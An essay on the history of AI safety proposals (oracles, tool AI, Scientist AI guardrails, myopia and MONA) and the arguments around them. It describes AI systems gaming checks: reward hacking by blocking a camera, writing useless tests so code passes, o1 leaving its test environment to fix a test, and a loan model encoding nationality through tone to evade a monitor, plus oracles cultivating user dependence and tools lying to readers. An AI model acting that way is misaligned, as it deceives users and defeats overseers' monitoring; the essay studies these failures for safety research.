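Most people who use a chatbot want advice rather than forecasts. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks what happens when a person relies on an oracle more and more. His example is a driver who checks an assistant's directions at first, stops checking because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone.

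In Oberman's model, *ε* is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the oracle's advice. In each round, the oracle can give its most helpful answer or a slightly worse one that builds dependence. The worse answer raises *ε* by a fraction *η* of its remaining distance to 1. The oracle gets less approval in that round, but a person who relies on it more also approves of it more in every later round.

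Whether a dependence-building message benefits the oracle depends on how long the relationship lasts. In Oberman's worked example, the message lowers approval by 0.1, *η* is 0.01, and each round counts 5% less than the one before. If the oracle sends the message first in a session of 15 rounds, it has 14 later rounds to make up the loss. It gains 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴), or about 0.097, which is less than it lost. In 16 rounds it gains about 0.102, so the oracle's best policy changes from answering to cultivating dependence. With no limit on the session, the oracle would keep cultivating dependence until *ε* passed 47%, which takes 64 messages by the model's formula.

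Oberman compares three safeguards. Checking at deployment that the oracle has little influence proves almost nothing, because the oracle's messages change that influence afterwards. A fixed cap on influence limits how much control the user can lose from then on, but does not undo earlier steering. A reset after a short enough session removes the oracle's incentive to make the user dependent on it, though a user who starts out trusting may still follow a lot of advice within the session. Armstrong and O'Rourke had already insisted that a low-bandwidth oracle's reward cover only one answer. Oberman's calculation shows that, under his assumptions, somewhat longer episodes can also be safe.

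The result is purely theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative. The model omits sensible users who treat advice as information and make a different plan, and nobody has measured *η* for a real chatbot. The result is relevant to the early dispute because a patient oracle of ordinary ability can gain control if it earns approval over many conversations.

### Nine years for a short formula

Very little of this research needed a modern model. The main results of Armstrong and O'Rourke, Oesterheld and colleagues, Hudson, Boeken and colleagues, and Oberman are proofs or algebra. The network in the company experiment had about 3,600 adjustable numbers, a size that researchers could train in the 1980s. Statisticians had used squared error to score forecasts since 1950. Someone could have written the counterfactual oracle's reward in 2008, the year of Yudkowsky's post, or well before. The lack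 of modern models explains much of the history of boxing, but it doesn't explain the timing of the central results on oracles.

Whether systems that developers actually train learn to steer their readers is a different question, and answering it requires capable models. Hudson deliberately built the incentive to steer into his networks, so his experiment tests the fix but not how often the problem occurs. Researchers could have begun testing language models for steering around 2020.

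It is much harder to show that the dismissal caused the nine-year wait. Yudkowsky's main objection was difficulty, not circumvention, and he kept returning to the idea. Bostrom, Sandberg and Armstrong still worked on oracles, and by 2017 Armstrong was affiliated with MIRI, so the critics' own organisation did not shun the subject. Othman, Sandholm and later Perdomo came to the problem from economics and machine learning and did not need encouragement from an internet forum. Nobody has said publicly that they dropped work on oracles because of the 2008 post. The post may have discouraged someone, but the field had only a handful of people, and even a simple idea can take years to occur to anyone in a group that small.

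Unlike the experiments on boxing, some of the later work addresses the case that critics had in mind. Armstrong and O'Rourke removed the oracle's incentive to manipulate anyone, even when they allowed it unlimited intelligence. But they assumed control over its goals, which Yudkowsky had already identified as the problem. The work on scoring rules addresses a more modest question about any forecaster with influence, and its results apply to weak systems as well as strong ones.

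The steering claim is weaker here than it was for large engineering projects, because a few theorists with no laboratory did all this work and could have done it earlier without drawing many people away from other work. But an earlier start might not have changed much, because the oracle designs reward accuracy on answers that are hidden from people, while companies trained their chatbots partly on the approval of people who read every answer. None of these papers reports a company using a counterfactual oracle.

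## Tool AI: from the 2012 exchange to Scientist AI

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed an oracle that gains nothing by influencing its readers. Five years earlier, Holden Karnofsky had argued that most software already has this property, because nobody builds it to gain anything. People kept asking Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, to assess the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), posted on LessWrong that May, he declined to recommend it. One of his three main objections was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. He was describing ongoing neglect, unlike the people who complained about boxing in 2022 and 2023.

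### Google Maps with a better predictor

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. He thought the program had no quantity of its own to maximise, and so no reason to trick the driver. He also thought an AGI could work the same way, and that people should expect it to, since nearly all existing software could work that way.

He had sketched such a system a year earlier in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. The exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) includes a few lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The program goes through a list *A* of possible actions and finds

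*b* = the action *a* in *A* with the highest *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)).

Here *D* is a fixed body of data, *f* predicts what will happen if someone takes action *a*, and *U* scores how well the result matches what the user asked for. A tool displays *b* with its likely consequences, whereas an agent carries out *b*. Programmers who can separate the calculation from this last step can choose whether to build a tool or an agent. Karnofsky thought only *f* had to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

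He complained that the institute had published almost nothing about this choice. Its papers seemed to him to assume that an AGI would be an agent, and *Dreams of Friendliness* did not explain why a powerful optimiser couldn't stop at displaying its result. He argued that the institute's work on the goals of agents was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind of system. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and thought the point about tools was mistaken, but he conceded that the institute had not answered it in clear writing.

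### Tallinn's master program

Tallinn had already objected in the emails that someone could write a trivial "master" program that queries the predictor for the best next step, carries it out and repeats. He imagined one that keeps querying it for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also expected competition to push owners to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a person.

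Karnofsky replied that connecting Google Maps to a car's controls is neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. Google had announced its self-driving car project seven months earlier. He worried more about a greedy owner who would use the tool to design superweapons, and he didn't think any theory of Friendly AI would restrain them.

Tallinn's objection differs from the circumvention dismissal because a human removes the restriction, and the AI can be perfectly docile throughout. Stuart Armstrong later came closer to the dismissal in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). A tool that looks for the best plan within its owner's resources will count itself among those resources, and it may be cleverer than anyone else available. Its best plan may therefore be for the owner to use it as an agent. The owner can still refuse, but only after recognising that the plan would turn the tool into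 an agent.

### Yudkowsky's four answers

In June 2012, Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky that work on Friendly AI would not be wasted even if tools turned out to be the best approach. He argued that a planner and an agent both need a model of the world, and that the designers of either have to solve problems such as how the program finds its user within that model. He compared Karnofsky's view to thinking that an expert at increasing orange sales could not do the same for bananas. He conceded that the designers of a tool that never rewrites its own code would avoid some problems. His argument is about how researchers should spend their time, and it would hold even if no AI ever tried to get round a restriction.

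Yudkowsky also argued that "show me a plan" hides unsolved problems. Even Google Maps can't check every route, and a general planner would have to use shortcuts to search a far larger space, which would affect the answers it finds. Its builders also couldn't just copy human prediction and run it faster. He gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, where mathematicians took fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20. A planner that improved on this would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

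A tool AI would also have to explain its answers. The only full justification for one of the chess program Deep Blue's moves was a search tree of billions of positions, and a biologist might be unable to check why a stretch of DNA should cure cancer. If the designers score the explanations, the score can reward bad ones. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The tool answers that the patient will soon die of it and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. If the designers score the outcome instead of the accuracy of the patient's beliefs, the tool may score best by telling a useful lie.

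This is the one part of the reply that resembles a circumvention dismissal, since the tool obeys the rule against acting and still does harm through its reader. Whether the example works against Karnofsky depends on what *f* predicts. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a thread devoted to the tool argument, had noticed that it could mean either of two things:

- what happens if people carry out action *a*
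- what happens if the program displays *a*

A program that uses the first meaning does not calculate the effect of its words, so it cannot choose a report because of the despair it will cause. This is the most natural reading of Karnofsky's pseudocode, but the pseudocode leaves the display step undefined. If a designer defines a good display as one that produces certain beliefs in the user, the program will choose its words for their effect. Yudkowsky had found a real gap, though a designer could fill it with a fixed template that takes no account of the reader.

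Yudkowsky answered the charge of negligence by arguing that tool AI was not an obvious idea. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good had not proposed it, the leading textbook did not mention it, and other researchers each accused the institute of ignoring a different favourite solution. He also argued that software does not naturally take the form of advice, since computers reallocate memory without a user's approval and trading programs place orders in microseconds. A commenter objected that the researchers Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins both considered tool AI the most likely course. Yudkowsky's answer is a fair defence of the institute's silence up to May 2012, but it does not address what the institute should have done afterwards.

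Finally, he argued that AI safety specialists should judge which design is safer, because they would know what routing a plan through a human achieves. He said he had thought about this question a lot but had made little progress in stating the answer precisely.

None of this was advice against working on tools. In a separate comment, Yudkowsky rejected the slogan that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, and he did not completely deny that a tool might be safer. He did dispute that calling a program a tool made the mathematics easier.

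Karnofsky pressed him for evidence, suggesting that the institute give detailed examples of existing algorithms whose developers could not rely on inspecting and adjusting a working tool and had needed something closer to a proof of safety beforehand. Another reader offered cryptographic software and the space shuttle's navigation code as examples. The discussion soon turned to whether Google Maps was a fair comparison for an AGI.

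### Karnofsky changes his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was directing grants at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, and had become an advocate of work on AI risk. He explained why in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and a longer companion document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. In 2012 he had thought that experts ignored the institute because they had a good argument against it, probably the one about tools. But after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Karnofsky saw no AI researcher make that argument.

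The technology had also changed. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and deep learning made it very hard to see why a program ranked one answer above another. Karnofsky had considered both possibilities in 2012 and thought them unlikely. He now saw a greater risk that the tool approach would prove infeasible, though he did not say it had no potential.

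### Branwen's agents and Drexler's services

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued the same year in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would abandon tool AIs even if they were safe, partly for economic reasons. If human review takes up a fraction *h* of the time needed for a decision, speeding up everything else can make the decision at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can at most double its speed by automating the rest. The overseer may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, the humans at first improved the programs' play, but from about 2007 opponents increasingly won by exploiting the humans' mistakes.

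Branwen also thought that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to collect, how long to think and which experiment to run learns faster than one that takes its data as given. He offered a short proof that an agent can always match a tool's performance, since it can refrain from acting whenever action doesn't help. He noted that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to refrain. The proof also covers only performance and not safety, which was Karnofsky's reason for preferring tools. One critic replied that most of a system's intelligence would come from training on fixed data, and that agents would use the result.

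In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expected companies to automate one task after another with separate AI services, each with a limited job, a limited budget and an end point. One service might translate, another design circuits, and others develop and test new services. Together they could do everything people expected of a superintelligence, including speeding up AI research, so people could build a single agent with long-term goals of its own but wouldn't need to. Drexler's proposal relies on dividing the work and doesn't require a human to approve every step, so Branwen's point about delay has less force against it.

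### How the forecasts did

Developments from 2020 to 2022 favoured Karnofsky's view. The most general AI systems of the time were language models that mostly returned text, and developers had trained them on prediction without first building an agent. His hope of seeing the reasons behind each answer fared worse, as he had acknowledged by 2016. Drexler's forecast was partly right. Companies surrounded their models with narrower services such as search engines and code interpreters, but a single model now translates, writes programs and gives advice, so tasks are much less separated than he described.

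People also built Tallinn's master program. By Branwen's account, within weeks of OpenAI opening access to GPT-3 in June 2020, somebody connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. In March 2023 a programmer released Auto-GPT, which prompts GPT-4 for a plan, carries out a step, feeds back the result and prompts it again. It was easy to write but often got stuck in loops. Turning a predictor into an agent was as trivial as Tallinn had said, but making the agent good took several more years and a lot of training.

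The laboratories did that training, partly with reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, and from 2024 they sold the resulting agents. Branwen had predicted this on economic grounds. The history supports his argument about intelligence less clearly, because developers still start by training models to predict a large body of fixed text, as his critic had said, and train them to act afterwards. In a note added after GPT-3, Branwen wrote that he had considered the danger of agent-like planning inside a tool mostly theoretical until he saw how well a text predictor could imitate an agent.

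Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the subject in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its makers intend. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. They also say that laboratories are making agents on purpose, because customers want them. That deliberate effort makes it hard to tell how much agency would have emerged without it.

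### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues returned to the idea of a powerful AI that does not act, and proposed a "Scientist AI". Its two main parts are a world model, which produces hypotheses that could explain the data and gives each a probability, and an inference engine, which answers questions by averaging over the hypotheses instead of trusting the most likely one. The system gets no reward for what happens after it answers. Bengio and his colleagues hope that more computing power would bring its probabilities closer to the correct ones and so make it safer.

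The system could help scientists directly, but it could also serve as a guardrail on an agent. Before the agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. For an action *a*, data *D* and hypotheses *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the estimate is

P(harm | *a*, *D*) = Σ P(*h*ᵢ | *D*) × P(harm | *a*, *h*ᵢ).

Suppose an agent proposes to delete some old files, the threshold is 1%, and the world model has three hypotheses. The numbers are invented.

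| Hypothesis | Probability | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the files | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Some people use them, but there are backups | 8% | 5% | 0.40% |
| They are the only copies of medical records | 2% | 90% | 1.80% |

The contributions add up to 2.29%, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that used only the most likely hypothesis would have put the risk at 0.1% and allowed it. If someone then finds that the files are not medical records, the probabilities of the other two hypotheses rise to about 91.8% and 8.2%, the estimated risk falls to 0.5%, and the guardrail allows the deletion.

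The estimate would also be 0.5% if the world model had not accounted for medical records. The two cases look the same from outside, but in this one the guardrail has failed. This is a version of the old objection that designers can block only the misuses they think of, except that the world model now has to predict them. A capable model should miss fewer misuses than a human designer would, but an agent more capable than the model might find the ones the model misses.

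In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues had studied a more cautious rule. It selects the hypothesis with the highest product of probability and chance of harm, and uses the chance of harm under that hypothesis as the estimate. In the example this is the medical-records hypothesis, so the estimate is 90%. They proved that under suitable conditions, and with enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk. They also tried guardrails in a small simulated game in which some of an agent's choices can cause an explosion. The proof requires the true hypothesis to be on the list, and a rule this cautious may block a great deal of harmless work.

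In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. The February 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no trained system, so it gives no evidence of how often such a guardrail would miss a real agent's harmful actions or block its useful ones.

### The predictor and the loop around it

Tallinn's objection fully applies to Scientist AI. Anyone with access could write a master program that turns it into an agent, and a better predictor would make a better agent. Bengio and his colleagues accept that people could misuse the system this way. Their design aims to prevent an AI from acquiring goals that nobody gave it. Stopping people from building an agent around it requires access controls and laws, though the guardrail can help by vetting what an agent tries to do.

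The Scientist AI proposal includes a more technical answer to the worry that a text predictor learns to imitate agents. An ordinary language model learns to continue what people write, including their schemes and deceptions. A Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it and look for an explanation, which may be that the writer was lying. If this works, the system can understand an agent without imitating one, but only experiments can check whether training produces such a system.

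The guardrail has a clear speed advantage over Karnofsky's 2012 tool, which waits for a human to read its plan. Branwen expected companies to eliminate that delay. An automatic check could take a hundredth of the time of a decision or less, so a company that adopted it would lose little speed, and the commercial objection to tools mostly disappears. But the automatic check also mostly removes the human judgement that Karnofsky was counting on.

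### What people could have tried after 2012

Researchers could have immediately begun testing how much safety a human's approval adds, the question that Yudkowsky had trouble stating precisely. By 2012 chess programs had been stronger than any human for years, so researchers could have given players a program's suggested moves, planted some blunders among them, varied the length and style of the explanations, and counted how many blunders the players caught. Psychologists had run similar studies of pilots who trusted faulty automatic warnings. The results would have applied only to chess and to honest mistakes, but they would have tested Karnofsky's assumption that people can usefully check plans that are better than their own.

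Researchers could also have worked on the guardrail in 2012, since averaging over hypotheses is elementary probability and an ordinary computer of the time could have run a game with a few options and an explosion. They could not have examined how agent-like a trained predictor becomes, or made a serious attempt to build a Scientist AI, before large language models existed.

Little evidence suggests that anyone gave up the feasible part of the research because of the argument that an AI would circumvent its restrictions. Most of Yudkowsky's reply was about difficulty and priorities, and Branwen's essay was about incentives. Karnofsky is the person most likely to have held back, because he believed in the idea and later controlled a large budget. He says he changed his mind because of the rise of reinforcement learning and the silence of AI researchers. Drexler and Bengio knew that such ideas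 had critics and pursued them anyway.

A stronger case for delay would rest on how the two sides argued. Karnofsky had asked for examples from existing software, but both sides kept arguing from analogies, though a modest experiment could have settled part of the disagreement. Neither man was an experimenter, and the institute employed few people who were. The experiment might have shown companies earlier how little they could rely on a tired employee's approval, but it probably wouldn't have changed what they built, since they turned to agents for the reasons Branwen gave.

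## Myopia: from approval-directed agents to MONA

Karnofsky's tool would show a person its plan and wait for a decision. In December 2014 Paul Christiano proposed a system that acts without waiting, but picks the action the person would have approved of. He called it an approval-directed agent. In his example, an AI called Arthur has a human overseer called Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if Hugh thought it over at length, and takes the option with the highest expected rating.

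### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Christiano restated the rule in *Abstract approval-direction*, a page on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky had helped to found. The agent picks the action *a* that maximises *V*(*a*), which is how good its operator would consider the action on reflection. A goal-directed agent scores outcomes instead, so it will carry out a plan that nobody understands if it expects a good result. An approval-directed agent has no reason to do that, because its operator would not rate such a plan highly.

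Christiano accepted that this limits Arthur. An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so Arthur's decisions are only as good as the weaker of the two allows. In chess, for example, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano hoped to raise the limit by strengthening the overseer and the agent together, a little at a time. He also expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur acts carelessly, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the error.

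Hugh still has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if he drives across it, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates driving onto a collapsing bridge at −1,000 (a number invented here), the expected rating of crossing is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so Arthur turns back.

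When Christiano reposted the essay in 2018, a commenter objected that a thorough enough search through possible actions would find one whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving it. The reply was that Hugh should be smarter than whatever process generates the proposals, and that building such a Hugh was the purpose of Christiano's larger research programme.

### Short-sightedness at MIRI

Alignment researchers began using the word "myopia" in 2019. Evan Hubinger hoped myopia would help prevent an AI from behaving well during training so that it could pursue its own goals later.

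Abram Demski developed the idea in *Partial Agency* (2019), where he asked why short-sighted learners are so common. An invented example illustrates his answer. A predictor can give up 0.1 points on today's question to make tomorrow's easier and gain 1 point there. A training method that adds up both days rewards the sacrifice with a net 0.9 points. A method that scores each question separately penalizes the sacrifice by 0.1 points, and tomorrow's extra point rewards whichever parts of the network answer tomorrow's question, including parts that sacrificed nothing, which Demski compared to parasites. He concluded that training on separate examples tends to produce short-sightedness without anyone having to build it in.

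Demski also wrote in the post that he had mostly been interested in removing limits on what an agent takes into account. He expected strong pressure on any agent to use every channel of influence it has, and wrote of attempts to engineer limits, "I tend to assume they'll fail". He had therefore thought that research should concentrate on understanding and aligning unlimited agents. This is the best first-person evidence so far that expecting agents to circumvent limits affected what a capable researcher chose to study. But Demski was describing a leaning, and he named no project that he had given up. His own work was theoretical, so any lost research was probably theoretical too.

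He also did this rethinking at MIRI. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) listed MIRI as Demski's affiliation in February 2019, and Hubinger was a research fellow there by 2020. Much of the early writing on myopia thus came from the organisation whose co-founder had made the circumvention dismissal famous. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that MIRI's views kept people away from the subject.

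Demski's post also drew objections about circumvention. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, suggested that a capable enough model might come to care about the recorded error itself, then take over the computer and overwrite the stored answer. Another commenter said they would be very surprised by this, because a model would need a detailed picture of its own hardware to have such a goal, and training usually finds simpler goals.

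Supporters of myopia also looked for such flaws themselves. In *Open Problems in Myopia* (2021), Hubinger and Mark Xu worried that a myopic agent might still cooperate with other versions of itself. It could reason that it would probably not exist unless agents like it deferred to their predecessors, and so defer as well. They also pointed out that myopia alone doesn't make an agent safe, because an agent can be myopic about any goal, including doing as much damage as possible in the next minute. They treated these as problems to solve, although a critic could have used either as a reason to drop the idea.

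### A box that is not worth leaving

"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" (2020), by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, combined myopia with boxing. In their proposed setup, an operator sits in a sealed room with the computer that runs the AI, talks with the AI and types in its rewards. The AI maximises only its reward for the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door.

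This directly answers the AI-box game. The AI may be able to talk the operator into opening the door, but like the counterfactual oracle, it would gain nothing by escaping, because it collects no reward afterwards.

The weak point is what the AI believes about its reward. Its experience fits equally well with the reward being whatever the operator types and with it being whatever number is finally stored in the computer's memory, which somebody outside could change after the door opens. Under the second hypothesis, the AI would have an incentive to influence the outside world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter therefore penalised hypotheses for the computing resources they need, and assumed that modelling the outside world as well as the room takes more resources than modelling the room alone. They proved that under these assumptions the AI eventually, with probability 1, stops relying on hypotheses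 of the second kind, and that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human would in its place.

"Eventually" sets no date, so the theorem does not establish how the AI behaves early on. In a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen acknowledged that he had not proved the agent would be superhuman, though he thought it would be vastly superhuman. The theorem also applies to an idealised reasoner that weighs up hypotheses in a way nobody uses to train neural networks.

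### What Yudkowsky and Ngo objected to

Yudkowsky's "Challenges to Christiano's Capability Amplification Proposal" (May 2018) criticised the programme that had grown out of approval-direction. Christiano proposed to train an AI to imitate a person working on a question for a short time, let many copies of the AI work together on harder questions, train a new AI to imitate the group, and repeat.

Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a decent person would be as well aligned as that person, but he did not think the same was true of a system trained to maximise the person's approval. Exact imitation would also take a great deal of computing power, and he expected inexact imitations that used less to have unintended features that the training data could not rule out. He doubted that many short-lived copies could together understand a subject that none of them had time to learn. He also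 saw no reason to assume that a system would behave well just because its parts did.

Yudkowsky doubted that the method would produce the system Christiano described. Very little of this is a circumvention dismissal, which would claim that the finished system would break out of its restrictions. The work continued despite these doubts, and in October 2018 Christiano and two colleagues at OpenAI published a small amplification experiment on algorithmic problems.

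Richard Ngo's "Arguments against myopic training" (2020) is more relevant to later work. Ngo argued that an overseer's approval is useful only if it reflects long-term consequences. If designers knew the ideal reward function, the best approval score for an action would be *Q*\*, the total reward that follows if the agent takes that action and behaves perfectly afterwards. An agent trained on either the rewards or the approval scores would do well by working out *Q*\*, which would require thinking far ahead. So myopic training need not produce myopic thinking, and it makes the overseer's job harder. Ngo also thought that an agent was unlikely to tamper with the reward by accident. Designers would have to prevent the agent from forming the intention, and he did not expect myopic training to help much with that.

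This argument weighs benefits against drawbacks, and it does not depend on an AI that outwits its designers. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post in his *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed with its main point but still saw a benefit in approval scores. He thought a small error in an ordinary reward could give an agent a reason to do something catastrophic, whereas a small error in an approval score probably would not. Shah was later the senior author of the MONA paper, which acknowledges conversations with Ngo about the failures of myopia.

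### Selection can restore foresight

In "Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested whether agents trained to be short-sighted stay short-sighted. An auto-induced shift is a change that a system causes in the data it will see later, as when a recommender changes its users' tastes. In the paper's simplest test, adapted from the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can accept a worse reward now to put itself in a better position at the next step. The researchers set the learning algorithm to ignore future reward, so the agent should have refused the sacrifice.

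It often did refuse. But some agents began to make the sacrifice when the researchers added a common outer procedure, in which several copies learn in parallel and duplicates of the best-scoring copies replace the worst. In the predictor example, a copy that sacrifices every day averages 0.9 points a day, and one that never does averages 0. Daily training deducts 0.1 points for each sacrifice, but the outer procedure selects copies by their total scores, so it favours the one that sacrifices. Some agents that used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed the test.

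In their tests, Krueger and his colleagues remedied this by rotating the learners among several copies of the environment, so that a learner that gave up reward usually left the benefit to another. In a recommender they simulated, strong outer selection raised performance partly by changing the users.

The experiments make the circumvention worry precise without assuming a clever AI. Myopia can fail because engineers add a selection step based on totals, perhaps without thinking of it as part of the training. An engineer who knows this can check for it.

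### One step of reward, many steps of judgement

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned approval-direction into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which no single step is enough to hack the reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent at step *i* to choose the action that maximises the expected value of

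*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + … , up to the last step of the episode.

Here *r*ᵢ is the immediate reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces everything after the first term with a judgement:

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ.

The immediate reward is *r*ᴵ, and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer at the time. The overseer can therefore prevent a hack without recognising it, as long as the overseer sees no particular merit in its first step.

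Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over some quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram of what affects what and look for a path from the agent's action, through the quantity, to something the agent is trying to maximise. Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, later rewards do not count towards the present choice, so the paths stop at the immediate state, reward and approval.

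Immediate approval remains on the list, so the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. This is the 2018 brainwashing objection, limited to a single step. The theorem also covers only incentives, which don't fully determine behaviour. An agent might find a hack by chance, or might have learned to favour it elsewhere in its training, a possibility for which Farquhar and colleagues cite Ngo.

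### Camera Dropbox in numbers

In Camera Dropbox, the simplest of their three test environments, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. The designers want only one box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. The agent gets 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. The designers' own score, which the agent never sees, gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each box after that. The step counts below are illustrative.

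| Plan | Steps | Agent's score | Designers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push one box into the hole | 6 | 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Block the camera, then push in both boxes | 17 | 2 − 0.17 = 1.83 | −0.17 |

An agent that maximizes total reward over the whole episode will block the camera. The step penalty can't deter it, because the reward for the second box offsets the penalty for 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50.

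For the MONA agent, the researchers set the approval for each move equal to the designers' score that an agent following the intended plan would earn from the resulting position. If a step towards the hole leaves five steps to go and a step towards the camera leaves seven, their approvals are 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and 1 − 0.07 = 0.93. After the 0.01 penalty for the step itself, the totals are 0.94 and 0.92, so the agent heads for the hole. Neither total includes the two points for a finished hack.

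The quality of the approval matters because the margin is only 0.02. If each approval has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent prefers the wrong step about 44% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues found that a one-step agent with noisy approval often failed at the task. Letting the agent plan a few steps further ahead could restore good performance without hacking, but agents that planned much further blocked the camera.

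They repeated the comparison with a small neural network. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data they released. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from the original runs, so they are not an independent replication of the training.

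### Two experiments with language models

The other two environments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each episode had two steps. In one environment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer.

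Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but useless. Asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a function that returned its input unchanged. A penalty of 0.002 per character made this score slightly higher than a function that really sorted the list, since leaving out the call to a sorting function saved eight characters, or 0.016. The model trained with MONA got the same grades for each step, but the code's score did not affect how it learned to write tests. Its code scored lower on its own tests and higher on good tests that the researchers had held back.

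In the other environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. In the invented data, the applicant's finances indicated the "correct" decision 70% of the time, and nationality indicated it every time. Correct decisions earned 1 and wrong ones −1, so the best score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model beat that score while rarely triggering a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance collapsed. The MONA model scored near 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

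In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone instead. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but it is poor evidence that the monitor caused the hiding.

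These are artificial tests with hacks that the researchers built in. They also tried an auction game in which ordinary agents could have colluded by taking turns winning at low prices. The agents explored collusion but never settled on it, so the test could not show whether MONA prevents it.

### What the overseer must not look at

A natural way to improve approval is to base it on outcomes. For the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let that copy make the decision, and used the result as the approval. The hacking came back, even though the trained model was now optimising only one step. It learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality.

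The same problem appears in a theorem that they present as good news. If the approval equals the reward that would follow under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy as good as the one ordinary training finds. MONA therefore need not reduce performance, but this is also Ngo's equivalence. In Camera Dropbox, suppose the overseer calculated approval from the flawed score of 1 per box. After a step towards the camera, the hack would take 16 more steps and score two boxes, worth 1.84. After a step towards the hole, the same hack might take 18 more steps, worth 1.82. The one-step agent would therefore block the camera. The short horizon protects the designers only when the approval comes from someone who does not count the hack as a success.

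Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank the ways of producing approval by safety. In the safest, the overseer predicts whether an action would help with the plan the overseer would follow. In the least safe, the overseer plays out the whole episode in the real world and reports the score, which amounts to ordinary training. The researchers expect that it will often be best for the overseer to judge how useful an action looks, assuming the agent will continue from there, without seeing what happens.

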